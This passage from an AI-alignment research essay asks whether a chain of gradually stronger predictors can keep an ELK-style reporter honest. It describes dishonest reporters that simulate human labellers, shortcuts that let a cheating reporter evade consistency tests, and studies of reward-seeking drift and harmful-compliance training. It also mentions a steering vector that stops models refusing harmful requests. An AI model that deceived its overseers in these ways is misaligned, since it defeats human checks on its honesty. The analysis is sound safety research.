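Smaller gaps would delay the failure. If the builder put another predictor between $M_8$ and $M_9$, an update would cost about 10 and the translator would survive that half-step. But the switching cost keeps falling and, on the same straight line, reaches zero a little over one full step later. The gaps would have to shrink towards zero with it, so no finite number of steps would carry the translator past that point. The argument works only if the switching cost has a floor above zero. It presumably does, since even a reporter that borrows everything has to specify what it borrows, but nobody has shown that the floor is high enough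 to be useful.

Research on language models gives some reason to think that switching from an honest reporter to one that simulates people could take little new information. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* found that reaching strong performance often took a program of megabytes or gigabytes when the starting model had only been through pretraining, but less than a kilobyte after post-training. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-1 update, the simplest possible, to each weight matrix they altered in a model with 32 billion parameters. This recovered 73–90% of the performance on reasoning benchmarks that full fine-tuning achieved. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) often came close to full fine-tuning with updates of less than a kilobyte, but only by using reinforcement learning on large models.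 If large models need less new information to change their behaviour, switching may well get easier towards the top of the chain. However, these experiments measured the information needed to solve problems, not to replace an honest reporter with one that simulates people. Honest updates could also take less information in larger models.

Christiano and colleagues expect reuse of this kind to be almost inevitable if the predictor and reporter train together. They still treat it as a secondary problem, for two reasons. Stopping the reporter from reusing the predictor's model of people wouldn't stop it from learning its own, which can still be simpler than translating honestly. And a reporter with its own model of people is a more general counterexample, because it applies in any domain and assumes less about the predictor. They were also quite sceptical that having people in the predictor's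 model of the world could help the honest reporter. They expect any trick that exploits the overlap to lead back to the case in which the predictor doesn't model people.

That ranking makes sense for a single jump, where the simulator's penalty of 100 is already lower than the translator's 200, so reducing it to 15 doesn't change which one wins. In a chain, the reduction does change the winner, because an update has a penalty of 20, which is lower than the penalty for switching to the simulator when that is 100, but higher when it is 15. Weight-sharing, the reuse of one model's parameters by another, is therefore a much more serious problem for the chain than for the proposals that Christiano and colleagues had in mind when they set it aside.

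One precaution would be to let the reporter read the predictor's state for the case in question but never run the predictor on new inputs. The state may describe the people in the vault but not what someone watching the footage afterwards would believe, in which case the reporter would have to compute those beliefs itself. But if the predictor represents those beliefs, perhaps because observers' reactions affect later events, the reporter could still take the shortcut by reading them from the state.

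### An intermediate model can help a dishonest reporter

Closely spaced predictors could also help a dishonest reporter pass tests. One test that Christiano and colleagues consider looks for odd patterns in a reporter's answers across many inputs. Suppose a harmless-looking action is a step towards hacking the camera. When the action occurs, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49% and the chance that the vault stops the thief at 1%, so the diamond will look safe about half the time. A person who notices the action but doesn't understand it would put each chance at 1% and expect the diamond to look safe only 2% of the time.

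A human simulator works from the predictor's footage. In half the cases the diamond looks safe, and the simulator has to explain why. It reasons as a person would and divides those cases evenly between tampering and a successful defence. Over many inputs, it therefore reports each about 25% of the time and almost never reports both, whereas independent events would coincide about 6% of the time. A direct translator reports 49% and 1%, without this suspicious correlation, so penalizing the correlation would count against the simulator.

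To disguise the pattern, the simulator has to compute which way the person's expectations are wrong. The obvious way is to run the predictor on several similar inputs, which takes a lot of compute if the predictor is huge. But a model only slightly better than the person could reveal the same mistakes. In Christiano and colleagues' illustration, the human's net has size $N$, the intermediate model $2N$ and the predictor $10^{12}N$. If the compute for a run is proportional to size, a thousand runs of the intermediate model take two billionths of the compute of a single run of the predictor. The cheating would then take far less compute than direct translation.

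Building a chain produces intermediate models. The basic scheme gives a reporter no incentive to exploit them, because it neither checks answers for consistency nor penalises computation. A builder who added those safeguards would have to prevent later reporters from accessing the earlier predictors. Even that might not be enough, since a model of size $2N$ is small enough for a reporter to learn on its own.

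### Whether early honesty lasts

The more general hope is that a model made honest early in training will stay honest. Recent experiments suggest that this depends heavily on what the later training rewards.

The most encouraging result comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which gave models different kinds of text about AI during pretraining and then put them all through the same post-training, with about 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. Models trained on positive accounts of AI remained more aligned than the baselines. So an early difference can survive a lot of further training, at least if that training also promotes safe behaviour, as it did here.

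In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested the opposite case. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model, to follow a short set of rules that included honesty and avoiding harm. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Halfway through, the models trained on the rules gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same reinforcement learning. By the end, the rates were about the same. Models trained without the rule against harm changed about as slowly as models trained with it, so the delay apparently didn't come from that rule.

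Lying, which the later training did not reward, barely increased in the rule-trained models compared with the original model. This is closer to the situation of a reporter in a chain, where the labels favour dishonesty only through the labellers' mistakes. But it's modest evidence for persistence, because the rule training had hardly reduced lying to begin with. Khursheed and colleagues also list mixed earlier results. In one, the effects of training against scheming degraded only slightly under further reinforcement learning, but in another, a small fraction of conflicting data erased some effects of alignment training.

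Replaying earlier training data can help a network retain what it learned first. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), small networks first learned rules of conduct and then trained in an environment that rewarded only task completion. Without the earlier data, networks at all four learning rates broke the rules with a probability above 0.99 after at most five exposures to each situation. When one network kept replaying all its earlier data, the probability stayed at or below 0.0001. A chain can replay its human labels at every step, but a human simulator fits those labels just as well.

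*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a difference much like the one between the two reporters. A model that does what its developers intend behaves the same as one that does whatever its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the same model on invented documents that described the grader's preferences in opposite ways. They did this with checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a task.

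| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards task completion | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run. This shows that ordinary training can make a model depend more and more on what it believes its judge wants, even though each update is small. It doesn't show established honesty breaking down, because nobody had trained the earlier checkpoint to be honest. A builder could adapt the test to a chain by changing what successive predictors believe about the people who label the answers, while leaving their beliefs about the vault alone. A direct translator's answers about the diamond should stay the same. If the answers began to follow the labellers' supposed opinions at some step, the builder would have good reason to suspect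 that the reporter had started to simulate the labellers.

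## When a stronger predictor represents the world in a new way

An honest reporter needs little updating only if most of the old translation still applies to the new predictor. In the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) counterexample to the chain, a predictor acquires a second, quite different way of forecasting the same world. ARC calls each way of forecasting a mode. The example uses the Game of Life, which Christiano and colleagues had already used to state their general argument precisely.

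### Two ways to predict the Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. These rules produce recognisable objects. A block is four live cells in a square, and it never changes. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps.

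Christiano and colleagues imagine people in this world who see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 region. They explain these numbers with a short list of objects. If a count of five moves across the map, they infer a glider. When two objects collide, people call the result "active" and expect it to grow and shrink at random. At each step they give it a 5% chance of decaying into a block and a 2% chance of throwing off a glider.

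The predictor in this example tracks cells. It considers many possible histories of the grid, discards those that contradict the counts so far, and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. Let $P(c)$ be the resulting probability of history $c$. To find the probability that object $o$ is at place $l$ at time $t$, the direct translator looks up the object's cell pattern and adds up the histories that contain it:

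$$T(o,l,t) = \sum_{c \text{ with } o\text{'s pattern at } (l,t)} P(c)$$

The human simulator extracts the counts $n(c)$ from each history and works out what a person would believe after seeing them:

$$H(o,l,t) = \sum_{c} P(c)\, P_{\text{human}}\big(o \text{ at } (l,t) \mid n(c)\big)$$

The human simulator and the direct translator can disagree about something as simple as a block. Four live cells around a dead one never change, and a block also has four live cells that never change. People who know only about blocks will believe they have found one, so the human simulator reports a block. The direct translator checks the cells and reports that there isn't one.

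To compare the complexity of the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues assume that only the translator's list of cell patterns and the simulator's human account of how objects behave add much complexity. A glider's pattern is tiny, but an irregular object that fills a square of 1,000 by 1,000 cells can take a million bits to write down, even though people may describe its behaviour as briefly as a glider's. Translation is therefore more complex than simulation if the objects people care about are large enough. It can also take longer to run, because the translator has to check every cell in the pattern.

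A second kind of predictor could track objects directly. It would store a glider as one entry with a position and a heading, and move it across empty space without simulating any cells. Translation would be close to a lookup, because the predictor's objects are the same ones people use. But this predictor would handle collisions badly, since their outcome depends on the exact arrangement of cells. A cell-based predictor can forecast collisions by applying the rules, but it has to update every cell. Both predictors forecast the same counts but share almost no variables, and ARC sees no obvious intermediate between them.

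### How a new mode produces a mixed reporter

Suppose the early predictors in a chain track objects, and the reporter $R_k$ translates them honestly. A later predictor begins to simulate cells as well, and averages the two forecasts:

$$p = (1-w)\,p_{\text{objects}} + w\,p_{\text{cells}}$$

The weight $w$ starts near zero and rises over many steps, so the forecasts can change as gradually as the builder likes, but the honest translation can't change gradually with them. As soon as the predictor uses both modes, a direct translator has to translate both, and the part that reads cells is as long at $w = 0.01$ as at $w = 1$. Adding more predictors in between doesn't shorten it. The small-gap argument fails here because it depends on honest updates getting shorter as the gap shrinks.

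Training could instead produce a simpler reporter that either ignores the cells or adds a human simulator for them. Which of these it produces depends on how much reading the cells improves the reporter's answers to the labelled questions. This improvement presumably grows with $w$, because the predictor then uses cells for more of its forecasts and keeps its objects less accurate.

For example, suppose that translating the new mode requires 150 units of information and simulating a person requires 100. Let the penalty be 0.0005 per unit, and suppose that adding either one alone lowers the error on labelled questions by $0.1w$. The simulator adds a penalty of 0.05, so it is worth adding once $w$ exceeds 0.5. The translator adds a penalty of 0.075, so it would be worth adding only once $w$ exceeds 0.75. By then the simulator already answers all the labelled questions that the translator would,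 so adding the translator doesn't lower the error further.

| Weight of the new mode | Gain from reading it | What the reporter does with the new mode | Share of the forecast it translates honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | Ignores it | 90% |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | Simulates a person | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | Simulates a person | 10% |
| 1 | 0.10 | Simulates a person | None |

ARC expects the result to be a mixed reporter, which switches between direct translation and human simulation depending on how the predictor represents the relevant knowledge. In the SmartVault, the old mode might represent people and solid objects, while the new one represents the camera's software using concepts that nobody has words for. If the old mode represents a theft, the reporter answers that the diamond is gone. If only the new mode represents it, the reporter gives the answer that a person watching the footage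 would give. The owner can't tell whether an answer came from translation or simulation. A long record of honest answers about ordinary thefts would mislead the owner into trusting the reporter in the cases it gets wrong.

As $w$ approaches 1, training puts less and less pressure on the predictor to keep its objects up to date. The honest part of the reporter then reads variables that are stale or gone, and training no longer favors keeping that part. Even if no single step replaced a working translator with a human simulator, the chain ends with a human simulator.

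A mixed reporter also makes the later steps more dangerous, so one new mode could weaken the whole chain above it. The small-gap argument assumes that switching to simulation takes at least a certain amount of added information, but a mixed reporter already contains a simulator of human reasoning. When a third mode appears, the reporter needs only a way to extract the footage from it. Even the old mode is at risk, because redirecting its questions to the simulator may now take less information than updating its translator.

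In practice, a reporter might learn the translation of a new mode one concept at a time, whereas in this version of the argument training adds all of it or none. Suppose that recognising gliders takes only 10 of the 150 units but provides a fifth of the possible gain. Training would add that part at $w = 0.25$, before it added a simulator. For everything else, the simulator would become worth adding at $w = 0.625$ and the rest of the translator only at $w = 0.875$. The reporter would then translate common objects honestly and simulate a person for rare and complicated ones. This is better than simulating everything, but the rare and complicated cases probably include most of the tampering.

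### Could the predictor bridge the two modes itself?

ARC considers a reply to its own counterexample. Even if no intermediate mode is obvious, there might be one that predicts better than an average of the old and new modes, and the reporter could adapt to it gradually. For instance, the predictor might simulate most of the grid with gliders, switch to cells in an important region, and contain its own translator between the two. The honest reporter could then send cell states through that translator and read the resulting objects as before, so it would need to specify only the connection.

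The reply works only if the predictor learns to recognise gliders among cells, as the reporter must. Zooming in on a region requires only the reverse, turning gliders into cells, which is easy once the predictor knows their pattern. A predictor would learn to recognise gliders if it also had to return the region to the faster simulation after a collision.

ARC answers that training may not favour learning such a translator. In the counterexample, direct translation is more complex than either mode, and the predictor could use the same amount of information to improve the new mode instead. If that lowers forecasting error more than learning the translator would, training will favour it, and the new mode will keep improving until it replaces the old one.

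ARC's answer is weak for ordinary gliders, whose pattern is so small that an internal translator would be short and would save a great deal of computation in empty space. The answer requires much larger objects, or some other mismatch that makes the translator long. ARC also compares the options by how much information they take to specify, but real predictors have limited running time as well. A predictor without enough time to simulate every cell may have to keep the object mode and some way of moving between cells and objects. ARC doesn't claim to have ruled this out, and writes only that the unfavourable case "seems easy to further assume".

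The exchange therefore shows that the chain can fail, but not that failure is common. This failure happens only if the predictor acquires a mode that shares little with the old one, translating that mode is harder than simulating a person, and the predictor doesn't build a usable bridge. Nobody has estimated how often all three conditions would hold together. Research on how networks change during training bears mainly on the first.

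### Sudden scores and gradual mechanisms

The classic examples of sudden learning are grokking and the formation of induction heads. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples but does badly on new ones for a long time, until its accuracy on the new ones suddenly jumps. An induction head is a component of a language model that continues repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text, it predicts B after the next A. Researchers linked the formation of these heads to an abrupt improvement in models' ability to learn from the text they are given.

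*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that found slower internal changes behind both of these apparently sudden new modes. In networks trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, the circuit for the general solution formed before test accuracy jumped. In language models, internal representations reorganised before learning from context improved.

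A model's score can jump without a jump in the underlying mechanism, because accuracy depends only on which answer the model prefers. Suppose a model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one rises smoothly from −0.1 to +0.1. Its accuracy on that question goes from 0 to 1 when the preference passes zero. If the preferences on many questions pass zero at about the same time, the score on the whole benchmark jumps.

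Wang and colleagues compared when internal and outward changes occurred in Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints from throughout their 143,000 training steps. They used 19 checkpoints of the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and 12 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of named entity. For each concept, they trained a linear probe to find the directions in the model's activations that represent it. They then measured how strongly the model's prediction error depended on those directions, compared with random directions and with a control probe trained on arbitrary labels, and called this measure Concept Energy.

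The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the probe's steepest improvement for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. When Wang and colleagues instead used the point at which half the total energy had accumulated, that point came before the steepest improvement for only 4 concepts in each model, so the ordering depends on how one dates the event.

They also tested the smaller model on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after a plural subject. The probe improved fastest around step 297 and Concept Energy first peaked around step 357, but the checkpoints were too far apart to show which came first. The model's own accuracy rose fastest around step 1,414, so the information became readable well before the model used it reliably. But some of the early signal may have come from individual words, because a classifier that saw only the last word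 before the verb reached 84.7% accuracy.

Part of this delay may come from the last stage of the model. A language model turns its final hidden state $h$ into a score for each word by multiplying it by that word's row $w$ in a matrix called the readout, which the model also has to learn. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) split the change in a word's score between two checkpoints into three parts. With 1 marking the earlier checkpoint and 2 the later one,

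$$h_2 w_2 - h_1 w_1 = (h_2 - h_1)\,w_1 + h_1\,(w_2 - w_1) + (h_2 - h_1)(w_2 - w_1).$$

The score can change because the hidden state, the readout, or both changed. After "The keys to the cabinet", the billion-parameter Pythia model at step 1,000 scored "is" higher than "are". When He and colleagues applied the readout from the end of training to the same hidden state, "are" scored higher. They also trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. With a faster readout, the model's output caught up earlier with the information in the hidden state, with little effect on the final loss. The training step at which a model seems to acquire an ability can therefore shift without much change in how well it finally predicts.

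This matters for a chain because a reporter reads the predictor's internal state, so a builder who watches only the predictor's answers may look for a new mode too late. And a jump in the predictor's score needn't mean that the reporter has anything new to translate.

### Tracking features through training

Researchers have compared checkpoints using a crosscoder, a small network that learns one list of features for several checkpoints, to see how gradually the internal state itself changes. Each feature activates on particular text and has a separate vector at each checkpoint. The vector's length shows how strongly the feature is present, so researchers can track the feature's growth and decline across checkpoints.

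Ge, Shu and colleagues applied this method to 32 checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025). Most new features began to form around training step 1,000, some abruptly and others slowly. Once formed, most remained in more than 60% of the checkpoints. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was moderate (0.31 across 100 features).

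Features that behave like induction heads appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in the larger model. Features that respond to the preceding word, a simpler ability that induction heads depend on, appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. The model may therefore have learned induction in many parts over much of training, even if its induction score rose suddenly. That would suit a chain of predictors, because a reporter could translate the parts one at a time.

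Most features in the 160-million-parameter model also changed direction sharply around step 1,000, ending up nearly at right angles to their earlier directions. A linear reporter trained before that point would be almost useless afterwards. If the directions all turned together, a single change of coordinates would repair the reporter, without a new translation for every concept. The measurements don't show whether they did.

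He and colleagues found that the readout also reorganised early in the Pythia models' training, between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through, or roughly steps 512 to 1,600. After this turning point, features rotated more slowly, and their final directions still resembled their directions just after it. A builder using checkpoints from one run could start the chain after this period, provided that people can still check the first reporter there.

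Starting later doesn't avoid every change of mechanism. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied subject–verb agreement in three language models with about a billion parameters each. The accuracy of one of them, Pythia, rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training text, then stayed level until training ended at 286 billion. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the right answer at different checkpoints. Many of the most important features contributed at both 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but many others contributed almost only at one of the two.

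After 1 billion tokens of training, the model relied partly on features for particular word fragments, such as "-ans" in "vans". By 4 billion it had a feature for plural nouns that refer to people. By the end of training it relied more on broader grammatical features, including one for nouns formed from verbs. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, separate features for individual languages merged into shared ones. The checkpoint at 55 billion tokens performed about as well as the one at 341 billion but had significantly fewer features shared between languages.

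This is the clearest evidence that a network can change its method for a task with no visible change in performance. A reporter that relied on the features at 4 billion tokens could lose part of its input by the end of training, and the loss wouldn't show up in the predictor's accuracy. The example is still far milder than ARC's, since both sets of features were at least partly understandable to people and many of them overlapped. Three checkpoints also can't show whether the replacement was sudden. Bayazit and colleagues caution that their estimates of each feature's contribution don't strictly prove that the feature caused the answer.

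Ge and colleagues saw something similar in a smaller model, on sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Three features that recognise the intervening phrase were, one after another, the largest contributor to the right answer. Replacing one part at a time is easier for a chain to handle than replacing a whole mode, because the reporter can keep the rest of its translation.

On balance, these studies make it less likely that ordinary training usually adds a whole new way of predicting in one step. But the evidence comes from small language models, mostly from one family, and mostly concerns grammar and word meanings that researchers had already named. A probe for parts of speech won't find a mode that represents sentences in terms nobody has thought of. A crosscoder could pick up parts of such a mode, but it would list them as separate features, without showing whether together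 they formed a second complete way of predicting. All of these comparisons also follow single training runs, so they don't show how much separately trained predictors differ.

The Game of Life would allow a more direct test. A researcher could train predictors on counts alone, check whether any began to track cells as well as objects, and train a reporter on questions that people could answer from the counts. Since the researcher would know the state of every cell, they could see exactly which answers came from translation and which from simulation as the predictors relied more on tracking cells.

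## What carries over between real models of different strength

Several groups have located a concept in one language model, then used a single simple map between the two models' internal states to find it in a separately trained model. Each experiment resembles one step of a chain, with a concept like truthfulness or sentiment in place of the diamond.

### Moving a concept with an affine map

The map is usually affine, which means that it multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a fixed offset. If $h$ is the smaller model's state on some text and $h'$ is the larger model's state on the same text, the map is

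$$h' \approx Ah + b.$$

Researchers fit the map by running both models on a lot of ordinary text without concept labels, recording the states at one layer of each, and choosing $A$ and $b$ to minimise the average squared error. Some also penalise large entries in $A$ (ridge regression), which makes the map less likely to fit noise.

A linear probe gives a state the score $w^\top h$. To use the smaller model's probe on the larger model, researchers fit a second map in the opposite direction, $h \approx Bh' + c$, and substitute it into the score:

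$$w^\top(Bh' + c) = (B^\top w)^\top h' + w^\top c.$$

The moved probe therefore has the weights $B^\top w$. This is the state map described earlier, with a probe as the old reporter.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's state to change its behaviour. They usually compute it as the average state on texts with a concept minus the average state on texts without it. Under the first map, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$, because the offset $b$ cancels in $A(h+v)+b-(Ah+b)$.

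Steering is a stricter test than probing of whether the larger model uses the direction, because a steering vector has to change what the model does. A probe can succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with the concept.

### From smaller models to larger ones

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) took three pairs of models and fitted maps in both directions between the models in each pair, with a penalty that encouraged each map to undo the other. Model stitching means running one model up to some layer, mapping its state into another model's space, and finishing the computation in that second model. They also tried a round trip, mapping the larger model's state into the smaller model's space and back before the larger model finished its prediction. The table gives the error in predicting the next token.

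| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Larger model after the round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million parameters | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion parameters | 2.52 | 2.36 | 2.66 |

The round trip through the weaker model's space removed information that mattered for prediction. The larger GPT-2 model lost about an eighth of its advantage over the smaller one, and the larger Pythia model lost about a third. The larger Gemma model lost all of its advantage and predicted worse than the smaller model.

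Single concepts transferred better. Averaged over eight classification datasets, a probe trained on the smaller Pythia model and moved to the larger one was about as accurate as one trained directly on the larger model. For steering, Chen and colleagues used vectors that make Gemma answer in another language, and tested them on 163 prompts that didn't ask for that language. The moved vectors worked on average, but for some languages they did about as well as vectors computed in the target model, while for others they did almost nothing. They tended to work better for more common languages.

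Chen and colleagues also moved whole sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is like a crosscoder for a single model. It rewrites each state as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. Moving one between the Gemma models raised the share of variation it failed to explain from 0.21 to 0.42. But on the larger Pythia model, training that started from a moved autoencoder took 30–50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variation than training from scratch, and the features turned less from their starting directions. This somewhat supports the idea that updating an old translation takes less work than building a new one, although computation is not the same as complexity.

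Some kinds of feature carried over better than others. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences to change the subject matter but keep the grammar. Features that activated on every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, usually carried over well between the GPT-2 models. Features tied to subject matter tended to carry over either very well or badly. The concept "the diamond is in the room" is about subject matter, so the average result is weak evidence of whether it would carry over.

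Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, studied the same two sizes of Gemma 2. They fitted the map for the base models on ten million tokens of text and added chat data for the versions trained to follow instructions. One of their steering vectors stops a model from refusing harmful requests. They computed it from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, moved it between the models in both directions, and had GPT-4.1 judge whether the responses were harmless. In either direction, the moved vector had about the same effect as one computed in the target model. On a set of multiple-choice tasks, moved vectors also changed the larger model's answers in similar ways to vectors computed in that model. However, they added the offset $b$ to every moved vector, whatever the concept, and this shared part may have made the effects look more alike than they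 should.

### Reading carries over better than steering

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared probing and steering in three models from different families: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted maps on 12,800 neutral texts and moved directions for truthfulness and sentiment between every pair of models, which gave twelve comparisons. For a fair steering comparison, they chose strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

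A moved probe kept 81–91% of the target model's own above-chance AUROC. A moved steering vector kept 44–93% of the native vector's effect, and it kept less than the probe in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Nine comparisons were inconclusive under the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker fixed in advance, so they treat the difference as a tendency.

The probe figures make moved probes look better than they are. If the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97, which is typical of this experiment, a moved probe that keeps 85% of the part above chance has an AUROC of $0.5 + 0.85 \times 0.47 \approx 0.90$. The moved probe then ranks a false statement above a true one about 10% of the time, more than three times as often as the target's own probe (3%).

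The maps explained only 13–47% of the variation in states on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A probe can therefore still work after a map loses most of the state, presumably because it needs only one direction. Moving enough of the state to continue a computation is much harder. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports that when the mapped state had to produce answers through the other model's output layer, linear maps between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B worked only at the very top of the network. Sadeghi and Becker's probes, by contrast, carried over from a layer less than halfway up. A chain built to answer a few fixed questions may need to preserve much less at each step than one that tries to keep everything the old reporter could express.

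### The widest gap tested

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) moved a single steering vector from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to three larger Qwen3 models, the largest with 235 billion. The vector makes a reasoning model continue its solution instead of stopping to check its work. Vitenko built it with a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an internal state in words and the other rebuilds the state from the description. Vitenko then measured how much the vector shortened the models' responses to 400 mathematics questions.

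| Model | Strength of steering | Tokens saved | Tokens saved by a moved random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 1.00 | 30.2% | – |
| 8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | −6.6% |
| 30B | 0.75 | 30.2% | −7.2% |
| 235B | 1.50 | 35.1% | −3.5% (on other questions) |

Random directions sent through the same maps made responses longer, so the maps alone didn't cause the shortening. The moved vector also shortened responses more than a simpler vector, the difference between two average states computed in the larger model itself. The simpler vector shortened responses by 26.7% on the 8B model and 25.9% on the 30B model. For the larger models, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on these questions, but by 3 to 6 points on competition problems.

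Vitenko tuned the strength for each model, choosing from the settings that kept accuracy acceptable the one whose savings came closest to the source model's. This pushes the savings towards the same number at every size, so the table is weak evidence that transfer doesn't get worse with size. The largest model also needed twice the strength of the other two.

Nobody has measured whether transfer gets worse as the gap between models grows with everything else held fixed. Chen and colleagues tested one pair of sizes in each family, and they connected the Gemma models at a later layer than the others, so the poor result for Gemma may not be due to its larger size ratio. Sadeghi and Becker's models were all similar in size. Bello and colleagues list the limits of transfer across sizes as an open question, such as whether a model with 100 million parameters can steer one with 70 billion.

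Parameter counts are also only a rough measure of the gap in strength between models, which is what matters to a chain. Vitenko's largest model has 138 times as many parameters as the source, but it uses only about 22 billion of them for each token, which is 13 times the source's total. A better experiment would move one probe from a small model to several larger ones in the same family, and plot the accuracy it keeps against the difference in how well the models predict text.

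### Do stronger models converge?

The later steps of a chain might be easier than the worst-case argument suggests if strong models come to represent the world in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening. They found that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances between items in their representations become more alike, and proposed that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. For text, according to *mini-vec2vec* (2025), this would mean that the measured similarity between "I love your dog" and "I love my cat" should hardly depend on the model.

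Researchers score this similarity in two main ways. Neighbour overlap takes an item $x$, lists its $k$ nearest neighbours in each model, and computes the share that the lists have in common:

$$\frac{|N_1(x) \cap N_2(x)|}{k}.$$

If 4 of an item's 10 nearest neighbours are the same in both models, its score is 0.4. The overall score is the average over all items. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares the full tables of similarities between items. If $K_1$ and $K_2$ are these tables after centring,

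$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K_1, K_2 \rangle}{\lVert K_1 \rVert \, \lVert K_2 \rVert},$$

which is 1 when one table is a positive multiple of the other. Neighbour overlap depends only on which items are closest, while CKA also depends on how the distant ones are arranged.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenges the evidence for convergence. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it, the central point is that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to convergence. For instance, researchers often compare many pairs of layers and keep the best score, which gives models with more layers more chances of a high one. The critique shuffles which items correspond to estimate the score expected by chance. After this correction, the rise in CKA with model size largely disappeared, while the rise in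 neighbour overlap remained. Larger models' representations were more alike in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so convergence at the larger scale remains an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that even researchers who accept that representations converge do not agree on what they converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more basic objection that, without some criterion for what a representation is about, similarity between models may be a spurious correlation.

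Agreement on neighbours alone would be of limited help to a chain. A row of points could be straight in one model and bent into a horseshoe in another. Almost every point would have the same nearest neighbours in both, but no affine map could straighten the horseshoe. A builder would need a more flexible map, which takes more information to specify and can go wrong in more ways.

Full convergence would help more, because the chain needs successive predictors to resemble each other. The predictors don't have to resemble people, as long as people can check the first reporter. But two strong models could share a concept that no earlier predictor had, and people couldn't tell from this what the concept means in human terms.

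### Why a map that works need not preserve meaning

Similar representations make stitching easier. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds the error after stitching in terms of kernel alignment, the family of scores that includes CKA. But a successful stitch doesn't mean that two models contain the same information, as Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) show in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*.

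Researchers trained one image classifier on plain patches of colour and another on greyscale handwritten digits. They then connected the early layers of the colour classifier to the later layers of the digit classifier and trained only the connection, using coloured patches labelled with digits. The digit classifier was 99.0% accurate on its own task. The combined model sorted the colours with 100% accuracy, even though its input contained no digits.

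Smith and colleagues also fed clusters of random vectors into a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. From the third block of layers onwards, the network sorted the clusters with at least 96% accuracy, compared with 76% on real photographs. In another experiment, they connected a network that classifies ten kinds of photograph to the last layer of a birdsong recogniser. The combined network was 88% accurate on the photographs, while the recogniser was 78% accurate on birdsong.

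The geometry makes this less surprising. An affine map on a space with $d$ dimensions can send any $d+1$ points in general position to any chosen positions. With only ten clusters in a space with hundreds of dimensions, the map therefore has plenty of freedom to move each cluster to a region the second network already assigns to one of its classes. Smith and colleagues likewise attribute their results mainly to clustering, and accuracy fell when they spread the random clusters out.

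This criticism only partly applies to the transfer experiments. Smith and colleagues trained the connection to produce the right labels, whereas Chen, Bello, Sadeghi, Vitenko and their co-authors fitted maps that reproduce one model's states from the other's on ordinary text. A map fitted without labels can't assign each cluster to the desired answer. It also has to match many kinds of text at once, which makes an arbitrary pairing much less likely.

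A subtler problem arises when two facts always occur together in the text used to fit the map. Suppose the vault's log reads "diamond secure" exactly when the diamond is secure. The larger model represents both facts separately, but the smaller model represents only the log's contents. The fit then has no basis for linking the smaller model's direction to one fact rather than the other, and ridge regression will typically spread the weight over both. The mapped probe appears to work perfectly until someone forges the log. Even then, it may give an intermediate score that depends on how strongly the larger model represents each fact.

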